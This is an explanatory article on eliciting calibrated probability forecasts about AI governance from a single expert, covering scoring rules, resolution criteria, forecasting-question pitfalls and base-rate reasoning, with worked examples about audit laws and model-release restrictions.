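# Eliciting calibrated probabilities about AI governance from a single expert

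## What is a calibrated probability, and what is an AI governance factor?

Expert elicitation means asking specialists to put probabilities on things that nobody yet knows. Risk analysts have used it for physical and economic quantities, such as the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide or the cost of a small nuclear reactor. People who work on AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and company practices that affect how humans control AI, now want similar probabilities. One example is the chance that the United States will enact, by 31 December 2027, a federal law requiring independent audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models.

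An expert can draw on recent events to answer this question. The FRONTIER Act would require large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent compliance audit, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Its sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, OpenAI endorsed the audit requirement, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). But the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the bill will lapse if it has not passed by then. Illinois already has an audit law, signed in July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), so the question has to say "federal" if state laws shouldn't count.

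Suppose the expert answers 30 per cent. Whether or not Congress passes the law, the outcome will not show that 30 per cent was wrong, because a 30 per cent chance allows for both. To judge the answer, an analyst has to check whether it reflects what the expert believes, whether it fits the expert's other beliefs, and how well the expert's probabilities have matched outcomes over many questions.

### Probability as a degree of belief

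In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk drawing on his own elicitations about climate and energy, M. Granger Morgan treats a number like the 30 per cent as a statement of one person's belief, informed by all the evidence that person has. The number is not a frequency, because nobody can rerun 2027 many times and count how often Congress passes an audit law. Two experts with different evidence can give different numbers without either having made a mistake.

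Morgan still requires belief in this sense to obey the laws of probability, and to converge on the observed frequency when there is plenty of evidence on identical repeated events. Suppose an expert gives 30 per cent for an audit law by the end of 2027 and 25 per cent for one by the end of 2028. Any law that meets the earlier deadline also meets the later one, so the probability for 2028 cannot be lower. A bettor could profit from this mistake by selling the expert, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the law comes by the end of 2027, and buying from the expert, for 25 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it comes by the end of 2028. The expert loses at least 5 cents whatever happens. If the law comes by the end of 2027, the two payouts cancel. If it comes in 2028, the expert owes a further dollar, and if it has not come by then, neither ticket pays.

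Words such as "likely" are too imprecise for this work. Morgan reports that when members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board put numbers on such words, the lowest probability they gave for "likely" varied over four orders of magnitude. The numbers for "likely" also overlapped with those for "not likely".

### Calibration, informativeness and the Brier score

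Forecasters are calibrated when the events they put at 30 per cent happen about 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability they give. For a quantity, such as the number of marbles in a jar, they can give a range that should contain the true number 90 per cent of the time. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017), a review of expert judgement in safety engineering, explains that people are overconfident if such ranges contain the true number less often than that, and underconfident if more often. Overconfidence is the usual fault, and Morgan finds it across 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions. It also occurs in physics, where for over two decades the confidence intervals around the recommended value for the speed of light did not contain today's best measurement.

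However, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being informative. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena answer the same ten yes-or-no questions about AI policy, and five of the ten events happen. Ruth says 50 per cent every time. She is perfectly calibrated, but her answers don't help anyone decide which events to prepare for. Omar says 80 per cent for five events, of which four happen, and 20 per cent for the other five, of which one happens. He is also perfectly calibrated, and his answers separate the likely events from the unlikely ones. Lena sorts the questions as Omar does but says 100 per cent and 0 per cent, so she is overconfident.

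What Omar has and Ruth lacks is informativeness, which is how concentrated a person's probabilities are compared with a flat distribution that treats all outcomes alike. Lena's answers are more concentrated still, but she has paid for that with calibration. The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, puts both qualities into one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

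Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. Eight of Omar's answers miss by 0.2 and score 0.04 each; the other two miss by 0.8 and score 0.64 each. The total is 1.60, or an average of 0.16 per question.

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Events that happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 50% on all ten | 5 of 10 | 0.25 |
| Omar | 80% on five, 20% on five | 4 of 5, 1 of 5 | 0.16 |
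| Lena | 100% on five, 0% on five | 4 of 5, 1 of 5 | 0.20 |

Lena is badly overconfident and still beats Ruth, whose calibration is flawless. A little algebra shows why. If one groups the answers by stated probability, the Brier score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus a term for the questions themselves:

Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

n_k is the number of answers in group k, p_k is the probability stated for those answers, o_k is the share of the group's events that happened, and ō is the share of all events that happened. Ruth gets 0 − 0 + 0.25, Omar gets 0 − 0.09 + 0.25, and Lena gets 0.04 − 0.09 + 0.25.

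The term ō(1 − ō) can make Brier scores misleading in policy work. Most bills in Congress fail. If 5 in 100 pass, a person who gives each bill a 5 per cent chance scores 0.0475 without having read any, so a low Brier score means little unless it is compared with other scores on the same questions. Ten questions are far too few to establish calibration. If someone's "80 per cent" events really happen 60 per cent of the time, at least four in a set of five will still happen about a third of the time.

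The squaring gives experts a reason to say what they believe. If an expert believes the probability is *q* and states *p*, the penalty to expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. An expert who believes 30 per cent and says so expects a penalty of 0.21; shading the answer down to 10 per cent raises it to 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The plain, unsquared gap between probability and outcome is not proper: under it the same expert expects 0.42 for saying 30 per cent and only 0.30 for saying zero, and so does best by pretending to be certain. Even a proper rule works only on people who care about their average score. A contestant who wants to finish first may gamble on extreme answers, and a lobbyist may care more about the headline number than about any score.

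Scoring also requires outcomes, and the audit question's outcome will not be known for a year. Analysts therefore add seed questions, whose answers they already know or will soon learn. The Classical Model, devised by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, scores experts on these questions.

### Three kinds of governance factor

An AI governance factor is a condition in law, institutions or company conduct that affects how people control AI, stated so that someone can assign it a probability or a quantity. The factors analysts ask about are dated events, measurable quantities, or conditions that nobody measures directly, and calibration applies better to some of these than to others.

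The enactment of the FRONTIER Act by a given day is a dated event. It either happens or doesn't, so the expert gives one probability, and the Brier score can be used without modification.

The share of frontier developers that have published a safety framework, a document on how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks, is a measurable quantity. The expert gives quantiles for it, such as a 5 per cent chance that the share is below 60 per cent, a 50 per cent chance that it is below 85 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance that it is below 98 per cent. An analyst can later check where the true share fell. Someone has to decide carefully which developers to count, because with only eight on the list, each one changes the share by 12.5 percentage points.

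Nobody measures "adequate enforcement" directly. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, only the Attorney General can enforce the Illinois audit law, penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the audit duty starts in 2028. An analyst could count audits and fines from then on, but a year without fines could mean that every company complied or that nobody checked. The audits may also fall short, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in *Scientific American*.

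Guidance from older fields advises analysts to avoid such questions. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, calls for quantities that are observable at least in principle, and *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* favours ones that the expert might observe directly. The same reasoning applies equally to AI, because nobody can tell whether answers to a question are calibrated if no outcome ever settles it. Rae and Alexander describe a similar problem in engineering, where some safety standards set target failure rates too low for anyone ever to demonstrate. An expert's probability that a system meets such a target is in practice an endorsement of its design and the process behind it. A "70 per cent chance of adequate enforcement" is probably a similar endorsement of the regulator,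 until the analyst replaces "adequate" with something observable.

### Does the field have experts in prediction?

There is no long record of countries deciding whether to audit AI developers, so an analyst cannot start from the frequencies. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, attribute much of the uncertainty about AI risk to missing historical data and to information that only developers hold, and they recommend structured elicitation with calibration. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls the choice between acting now and waiting for better data an evidence dilemma, because early rules may entrench ineffective policies and late ones may leave society exposed. Environmental health faced the same dilemma, and *The use of expert elicitation in environmental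 health impact assessment* concludes that formal elicitation is one of the few options left when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence. Morgan agrees about urgent decisions, but warns against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to research.

All of this presupposes that the experts can predict. Morgan says the method should be used only on topics where some people have predictive expertise, and extensive knowledge of a subject may provide little or none. He is most comfortable with matters of fact that rest on empirical science and well-validated models. The more the outcome depends on individual and social behaviour, the more he thinks one should ask whether anyone can predict it. Rae and Alexander make nearly the same distinction, between working out how much a given rate of carbon dioxide emissions will warm the planet and foreseeing what governments will do about it. The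 audit question is of the second kind, where it is less clear that anyone has predictive expertise.

Part of the trouble is that "expert" has two meanings. Rae and Alexander distinguish people whose judgement carries extra weight because of their qualifications and standing from people whose forecasts are especially accurate. They see three ways the first kind of expert might also be the second, and each applies to some extent to an audit law. Experts may have private information, such as a committee aide's knowledge of what the chair intends. They may understand the causes at work. A specialist in Congress knows the route a bill has to take and can see why Rep. Jay Obernolte's office stresses, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, that the bill would prevent a patchwork of state rules, which appeals to companies that operate everywhere. Such knowledge narrows the possibilities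 but does not reveal how several hundred legislators will vote. Or experts may be good at extrapolating from the past, a general skill that doesn't depend on knowing about AI.

Rae and Alexander doubt that these advantages help much without a reference class of similar past cases and prompt feedback on earlier forecasts. They argue that experience without feedback does not build expertise. They are writing about major accidents, which are rare. Their objection is weaker for legislation, because bills pass or fail every session and an attentive forecaster can learn from the results. It applies fully to forecasts of adequate enforcement, which get no feedback at all.

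But Rae and Alexander also report evidence that human choices can be predicted to some extent. A large forecasting competition on newsworthy events, many of them political, identified people who did consistently well. It is unclear from the competition whether they had a general gift for forecasting or just followed the news closely. Rae and Alexander conclude that only past performance, not a job title, can identify a good forecaster. An AI policy specialist therefore has to earn trust as a forecaster through their record on resolved questions.

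### Why one person often supplies the numbers

A panel would give the analyst several track records to compare, but panels take a lot of work. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* says that its formal elicitation methods need significant time and resources, and it lists lighter procedures, down to the judgement of an individual expert. Morgan's protocols take repeated rounds of work on format and wording before the interviews start.

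People who know both frontier AI and how government works are also hard to find, and the organisations the forecasts are about want to hire them. Of the contributors to the Carnegie report, one writer is now at Anthropic, another is at California's Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser is at OpenAI. An analyst trying to recruit ten such people would soon be asking some who have a stake in the answer.

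A report with a single author may have no expert panel. The author words the question, weighs the evidence and supplies the probability, and so needs skill in stating probabilities as well as knowledge of the field. Morgan brings a junior colleague to most of his expert interviews, someone who has just reviewed the literature and can point out when an answer conflicts with published work. Sometimes the expert had forgotten that work and changes the number, but more often the expert knows it and explains why it deserves little weight. A lone author has to raise these objections without a colleague's help.

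## How can a governance factor be turned into a question with a definite answer?

The question about a federal audit law by the end of 2027 doesn't specify what the audits must cover. Suppose Congress passes a law that requires audits of the developers' cybersecurity but not of the risks from their models. Two readers who know all the facts could still disagree about whether the event has happened, and nobody could score the forecast until they agreed.

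The usual test of a question is therefore whether two informed people, shown the outcome, would agree on the answer. Decision analysts call it the clarity test. To pass it, an analyst writes resolution criteria, the rule that decides the answer, before the expert gives a number. The criteria should fix the actor, the act, the threshold, the date and the source. For the audit question they could read:

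- Actor: the federal government. State laws do not count.
- Act: a bill becomes law. An executive order does not count, and neither does a vote in one chamber.
- Threshold: the law obliges at least one frontier developer to undergo a yearly audit of how it manages catastrophic risks, by a firm that it does not own or control. The duty may start later.
- Date: the bill becomes law on or before 31 December 2027.
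- Source: the official record at the Library of Congress. If the text is unclear, a lawyer named in advance decides.

Small changes to any of these can shift the probability a lot. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* concerned laws that substantively regulate AI, and its criteria required both chambers to pass a bill before 1 January 2026. Both had already passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent. According to the question's background notes, this Act deals with content and does not directly regulate AI systems or their development. A forecaster who missed that note could have answered close to 100 per cent.

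Thresholds matter just as much. In Metaculus' *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026?*, about a dozen users of the forecasting site gave an 89 per cent probability that the US would deny models to some entities, 10 per cent that it would deny them to 100 countries or more, and 3 per cent that it would deny them to everyone, with no licences or only secret ones. A report that the US "will probably restrict AI exports" could be based on the 89 per cent figure, while its readers imagine a denial covering everyone.

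### A restriction that did not count

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with very good records in earlier forecasting tournaments). Its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included a question on when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance by 2028, 50 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2034, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

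Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off access for every customer to be sure of complying, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute decided that the order did not count as the event that the panel had just placed around 2030. The criteria require a restriction on the release itself, and Anthropic had released the models three days before the order, according to Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*.

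Some forecasters had relied on that distinction when they predicted a late date, arguing that governments usually regulate how people deploy and use a system, and seldom whether a company may publish it. The June order fits their argument, so counting it would have penalised them for being right. The wording was clear enough to settle the case, but it did not cover an official's question of how soon a government would step in against a model it considered dangerous. The forecast suggested that this was as likely as not to take until 2030, and it happened within days.

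A harder case followed two weeks later, when OpenAI, at the administration's urging, first gave its new model GPT-5.6 only to entities that the government had approved. This time the limits came before general release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites sources who say the Commerce Secretary had warned OpenAI's chief executive against releasing the model without approval. When the limits ended in July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called them "restrictions" in its headline. If a government asks for limits and the company agrees, whether the government has restricted the release depends on how the criteria define a restriction.

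The question *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model*, on the play-money prediction market Manifold, handles both cases better. It resolves yes only if a government body legally requires OpenAI or xAI to restrict access to a model on security or safety grounds, and the model may be either released or still in testing. An order to OpenAI like the one Anthropic received would count, but a request would not. The market probability was 40 per cent before 2027. This can't be compared with LEAP's 25 per cent by 2028 because the two questions are about different events.

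The June order also shows why criteria should name a source. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government has not published the order. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026) dates the order's end to 30 June, but relies on a statement by Anthropic, which it lists as non-official, for the order's beginning. The question may stay unsettled if the criteria accept only government documents, but Bloomberg Government's report is enough if they accept credible press reports, because a US official confirmed to its reporters that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

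All of this applies unchanged to a single expert, and it matters more. A panel's organisers decide whether the event occurred, whereas an expert working alone may have to judge their own forecast, and vague wording lets them judge it generously.

### Asking for a date

LEAP asked when a restriction would come, rather than only whether one would come by 2030. This turned an event into a continuous quantity, the time until the first restriction. Forecasters answered with years, which are quantiles of that quantity. One forecaster's quantiles contain several yes-or-no forecasts, and an analyst can check the earliest of them in 2028. Quantiles are also what the Classical Model scores.

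A forecast for a single deadline leaves out the chance that a policy arrives soon afterwards. In autumn 2025, Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023) stood at 1.9 per cent for a restriction before 2026. (An API is the interface through which customers' software uses a model.) A comparable restriction, the order to Anthropic, came less than six months after the deadline. The 1.9 per cent may have been sensible with so little time left, but readers could learn almost nothing from it about whether the policy was coming.

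Dates also let experts check the yearly rate their answers imply, meaning the chance of a restriction in a given year if none has come before. LEAP's numbers put the chance of a restriction at 25 per cent by 2028 and 50 per cent by 2030. If none has come by 2028, the chance of one in the next two years is therefore one in three, or about 18 per cent a year. From 2030 to 2034 the rate is about 16 per cent a year. The rate before 2028 depends on what "by 2028" means. Counting from June 2026 to the start of 2028 gives about 17 per cent a year, so the rate hardly changes over the whole period. Counting to the end of 2028 gives about 11 per cent, which implies that the risk of a restriction will jump after that. An analyst should therefore specify a day as well as a year. LEAP's numbers are medians over many people, so these rates may not match any one panellist's view, but a single expert can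 do the same calculation on their own answers.

A median year alone doesn't account for the chance that an event never happens. In LEAP's eighth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They then gave the year, assuming that this happened. The experts' median answers were 80 per cent and 2050. LEAP defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost.

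An expert with exactly these numbers gives AGI by 2050 a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent. That expert would not reach 50 per cent until some time between 2050 and 2065, because the median expert gave 75 per cent by 2065 if AGI comes at all. But the institute's heading omits that condition and reads "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050".

### Shares of people are not probabilities

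The institute had already corrected a more serious mistake of this kind. An early LEAP question, from 2025, described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Panellists had to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for reality at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23 per cent, which the institute reported as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. After readers objected, it changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panellists will choose that scenario.

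Two experts can expect the same share of the panel to choose "rapid" and still disagree widely about how likely rapid progress is. Suppose Anna thinks rapid progress is 20 per cent likely. She expects 85 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 per cent if it doesn't, so her answer is 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 10 = 25 per cent. Ben also answers 25 per cent, but his probability of rapid progress is zero. He is certain that progress will be moderate and expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. Some panellists probably answered a different question from the one they were asked, and at least one has admitted doing so.

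The institute chose the odd wording because nobody measures "rapid progress", while a future vote by the panel gives an outcome to score forecasts against. The AGI question uses such a vote better, because "more than half of the panel will agree" is an event with a probability, though it is still an event about the panel. The *Long list of AI questions* instead leaves some answers to the best estimate of a "resolution council". An expert without a panel could similarly name a few outside judges in advance.

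It is easy to write a question that is even further removed from actual governance. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) was about whether the site's forecast of a federal mandate for AI safety checks would exceed 35% eleven days later. It resolved No, which reflects what the site's users predicted but doesn't establish whether the mandate will come.

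Ordinary surveys produce shares too, and readers often mistake them for probabilities. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts in 2026 about the world in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that more than 80 per cent of them expect AI governance to be fragmented, and 5 per cent expect domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. If "expect" means "think more likely than not", a share of 80 per cent is consistent with an average probability anywhere from about 40 to 90 per cent, and a share of 5 per cent with anything from about 3 to 52 per cent. The survey shows which way opinion leans, but an analyst can't use 5 per cent as the probability that institutions will keep up.

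### Likelihood on a five-point scale

In a Delphi study, experts answer repeated questionnaires and receive feedback between rounds. A Policy Delphi is a variant meant to map disagreement more than to forecast. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports one on European AI governance, run between April and June 2024. The 29 participants were mostly academics, policymakers and people from think tanks and NGOs. They rated how likely statements were, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), and separately how desirable they were, from very undesirable to very desirable.

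One statement is a vaguer version of LEAP's question on releases. The statement is that "in the next few years", safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on the development and deployment of increasingly large and capable models. Of 22 respondents, nine chose "unlikely" and nine "neutral", and the mean was 2.68 on the five-point scale. Converting these answers into a probability requires guessing what each point means. If the points stand for 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, the average is 44 per cent. If they stand for 1, 10, 50, 90 and 99 per cent, and "neutral" is excluded because it means "no opinion", the average is 28 per cent.

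The outcome is equally hard to settle. Ojanen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the absence of concrete restrictions had since confirmed the panel's forecast. Anthropic then received the order, about two years after the survey. No one can say for certain whether two years is "a few" or whether an order that lasted 18 days is "severe". Researchers can score such forecasts only by having other people infer probabilities from the words, as *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* does for fourteen documents on complex political subjects. The score then depends partly on how those people interpret the words.

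The main finding of the Delphi is a gap between what the experts want and what they think probable:

| Statement | Mean probability rating | Mean desirability rating |
|---|---|---|
| Robust global AI governance exists by the end of the decade | 2.91 | 4.38 |
| The EU sets up citizen panels or similar mechanisms for AI | 2.82 | 4.14 |
| The EU's AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer within five years | 3.23 | 3.91 |
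| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on large models | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 4.18 | 1.67 |

Ojanen and colleagues take the gap between the desirability and probability ratings as a sign that the speed of AI development is a real barrier to democratic oversight. The gap could also arise because global treaties and new institutions are ambitious, and ambitious plans often fail whatever the technology. Subtracting a probability rating from a desirability rating is also not meaningful, because the two scales measure different things.

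The ratings suggest that these experts weren't simply predicting what they hoped for, but don't rule out wishful thinking. A rating of 2.91 may still be too high for a global treaty, and the people who most wanted one may have rated it likelier than the others did. Checking this would require probabilities and outcomes. It is still worth asking a single expert both how likely and how desirable each outcome is, because readers can then look harder at the forecasts for outcomes the expert wants.

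### What would "adequate enforcement" look like?

Some of the most important governance factors fail the clarity test as they stand. Take the claim that, by the end of 2027, the EU will be adequately enforcing its AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. An analyst could replace it with four questions:

1. On 31 December 2027, will the AI Office's safety unit have at least 100 staff, by the European Commission's own figures?
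2. By that date, will the Commission have publicly announced a measure against at least one developer under Article 93 of the Act?
3. In the first AI Safety Index that the Future of Life Institute publishes in 2028, will at least half of the companies get a C or better for their safety frameworks?
4. In January 2028, will at least three of five lawyers, named in advance and independent of the Commission and the companies, say that enforcement has been adequate?

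The staffing number comes from a proposal by a group of AI experts, which artificialintelligenceact.eu endorses. Staffing may matter because Delphi respondents rated resources for the AI Office and national authorities as the most important factor in keeping EU regulation up to date. But a head count doesn't measure skill, which artificialintelligenceact.eu stresses is as important as the number of staff. The Commission could also hire 100 people but not let them act.

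The question about Article 93 covers regulatory action. Some LEAP forecasters saw the powers in that article as the earliest plausible trigger for a restriction on a release. The question would miss cases where the rules work without formal action, so a No would be as ambiguous as a year without fines in Illinois. Counting reported incidents instead would be worse. The Act defines "serious incidents" only for AI systems, not for the models inside them, as the Institute for Law & AI explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. A rise in reports could also mean either more harm or better reporting.

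Enforcement is supposed to change company conduct, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. But companies might improve for reasons unrelated to the EU, and the institute, an advocacy group, might change its method before 2028. The lawyers' vote stays closest to the original meaning of "adequate", but it leaves the lawyers to decide what that vague word means, so the expert has to forecast their opinions as well as the Commission's behaviour.

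LEAP makes similar trade-offs. It uses the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index to decide which countries count as authoritarian, and it measures cybercrime by the losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. That figure excludes losses that victims don't report.

Combining the probabilities for separate questions takes care. Suppose the expert gives 60, 50 and 40 per cent for Yes on the questions about staff, measures and grades. Multiplying them gives a 12 per cent chance that all three answers are Yes, which is right only if the answers are independent, and a Commission that hires more people is probably more likely to act. Without assuming independence, the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 40 per cent. If the analyst wants a single probability, it's better to define "adequate" by a rule, such as Yes on at least two of the three questions, and ask the expert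 how likely that is.

### Questions that begin with "if"

Policymakers often want to know what would change if a law passed. A conditional question asks for the probability of one event if another happens. For example, if Congress enacts the audit law by the end of 2027, what is the probability that at least three frontier developers will have published independent audit reports by the end of 2029? If Congress doesn't enact the law by its deadline, the analyst cancels the question and the expert gets no score. An expert who gives the law a 30 per cent chance of passing in time should expect a 70 per cent chance of cancellation. Adding a second, independent condition with the same probability would raise the chance of cancellation to 91 per cent.

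A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met, so most conditional questions never produce a score. Much of LEAP's ninth wave was conditional on slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. For 2031, the median expert predicted $46 billion in cybercrime losses reported to the FBI if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. At most one of these forecasts can be scored, and neither can if progress falls in between. Someone also has to decide which scenario came true, and that difficulty led LEAP to ask about its own panel's votes.

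If the expert is asked for one probability assuming the law passes and another assuming it doesn't, one of the two questions will be resolved. But the policymaker cares about the difference between the two cases, which can't be observed because only one of them happens. That difference also may not be the effect of the law, since Congress is more likely to pass an audit law after a scandal, and a scandal might push developers to publish audits anyway.

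An analyst can at least check whether the answers are consistent. Suppose the expert gives the three audit reports a 60 per cent chance if the law passes and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't, and gives the law a 30 per cent chance of passing. The overall chance of the reports must be 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 20 = 32 per cent. If the expert separately estimated that chance at 45 per cent, at least one of the four numbers has to change.

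## How is a probability drawn out of an expert?

If an analyst simply asks an expert for a probability for the federal audit law, the answer will depend partly on what the expert read that morning, which numbers the analyst just mentioned and how the expert hopes Congress will vote. A structured interview is meant to limit these influences. The analyst begins with a briefing and practice questions, goes through the evidence for and against, and only then asks for the estimate. Consistency checks and written reasons follow, with a review some months later.

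O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes such an interview within the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a protocol for groups. The experts write down their own judgements privately before any discussion, so this part works unchanged with one expert. O'Hagan adds that a scientist can also go through it alone, acting as both interviewer and expert. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, however, call a protocol structured only if it includes more than one person's opinion. They also warn that much of the usual advice on interviews comes from practice rather than experiments.

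### Before the first number

In the briefing, the analyst explains what the probability is for, reviews the resolution criteria with the expert and records any conflicts of interest. The expert then reads a short dossier of the relevant evidence and adds whatever is missing. O'Hagan recommends the dossier as a remedy for availability, the tendency to judge events more probable when examples come easily to mind. An expert who spent June working on the order to Anthropic may overestimate the chance of every kind of federal action on AI. The dossier should also list the bills that died in committee without making the news.

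But any number in a dossier can become an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. O'Hagan tested this on about 180 people taking his courses. He asked them, in random order, for the probability that more than 8 million people in England and Wales had described themselves as Muslim in the 2011 census and the probability that more than 2 million had. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, for both. The pattern held in all ten courses, apart from one reversal in one course. To avoid such effects, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues gave the 76 participants in a Great Barrier Reef study past data only if the data were public and the question was unclear without them (*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 2018). The dossier on the audit law should at least leave out other people's forecasts.

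Practice questions show whether the expert has understood the task. The European Food Safety Authority's first attempt at one remote method failed because the experts, judging by their answers, had not read or had not understood the emailed instructions. Some analysts use practice questions on neutral subjects such as sport or the weather, while others use questions from the expert's own field. Hanea and colleagues know of no study that compares the two and suggest using both. According to *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022), feedback that gives people the correct answers does little to improve their probability forecasts. It helps more to show them how often their intervals contained the true value and how confident they had been.

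### Starting from a base rate

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which the event happened. People often neglect it and focus on the details of the case at hand, so the interview should cover the base rate first. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe how this worked in the Good Judgment Project, their team in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. One question, opened in September 2011, was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year.

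The project's best forecasters started at about 20 per cent, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. This was sensible, because if the risk is constant, a 20 per cent chance over four months falls to about 11 per cent after two months without an incident. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, so the question resolved as Yes. Trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone, but one surprising outcome is weak evidence about a method that people use on many questions.

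The analyst has to decide which past cases are comparable to the audit law. In this invented example, she finds 150 proposals for a new federal safety duty on an industry, all with sponsors from both parties. Of these, 15 became law within 13 months of reaching a similar stage, so the base rate is 10 per cent. She counts rival bills with the same aim as one proposal, because the question is whether any audit law passes. If she had counted every bill on every subject, the base rate might have been 5 per cent.

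Then she turns to the particulars. OpenAI has endorsed the audit requirement. Suppose a leading company in the affected industry backed 9 of the 15 proposals that became law and 27 of the 135 that failed. Of the 36 proposals with such backing, 9 became law, so the estimate rises to 25 per cent. The same calculation works in odds:

odds after = odds before × (share of successes with the feature ÷ share of failures with it)

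The prior odds are 1 to 9. Backing was three times as common among the successes as among the failures (60 per cent against 20), so the odds become 3 to 9, which is again a probability of 25 per cent. Support from both parties can't raise the estimate, because every proposal in the comparison had it.

The formula also shows how strong the expert's remaining reasons must be. Moving from 25 to the expert's 30 per cent multiplies the odds by about 1.3, and Illinois's state audit law might justify that. Moving to 60 per cent would multiply them by 4.5, so the analyst should then ask which other fact is four or five times as common among proposals that pass as among those that fail.

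Some evidence suggests that base rates help with political questions. In *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), trained forecasters in the Good Judgment Project marked which of ten principles they had used in explaining each forecast. Only the use of comparison classes, the groups of similar cases that supply base rates, was associated with significantly better accuracy. Knowing the key politicians and their preferences made no significant difference. However, forecasters chose which principles to use, so those who looked for comparison classes may simply have been more careful.

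### Asking for one probability

Before giving a number, the expert should write down the best reasons on each side, especially reasons why their first impression may be wrong. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment by Koriat and others in which people became better calibrated when they had to give reasons against their own answers. The wording of the question can also help. Williams and Mandel found that people judged probabilities more accurately when the question named both possibilities, as in "How likely is Congress to pass an audit law, rather than not pass one?"

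These steps also counter wishful thinking, as does precise wording. Wintle and colleagues warn that vague language lets experts inflate a risk to be on the safe side, or play it down to avoid obstructing a project. An expert who wants audits might similarly skew the probability of a loosely defined "audit law".

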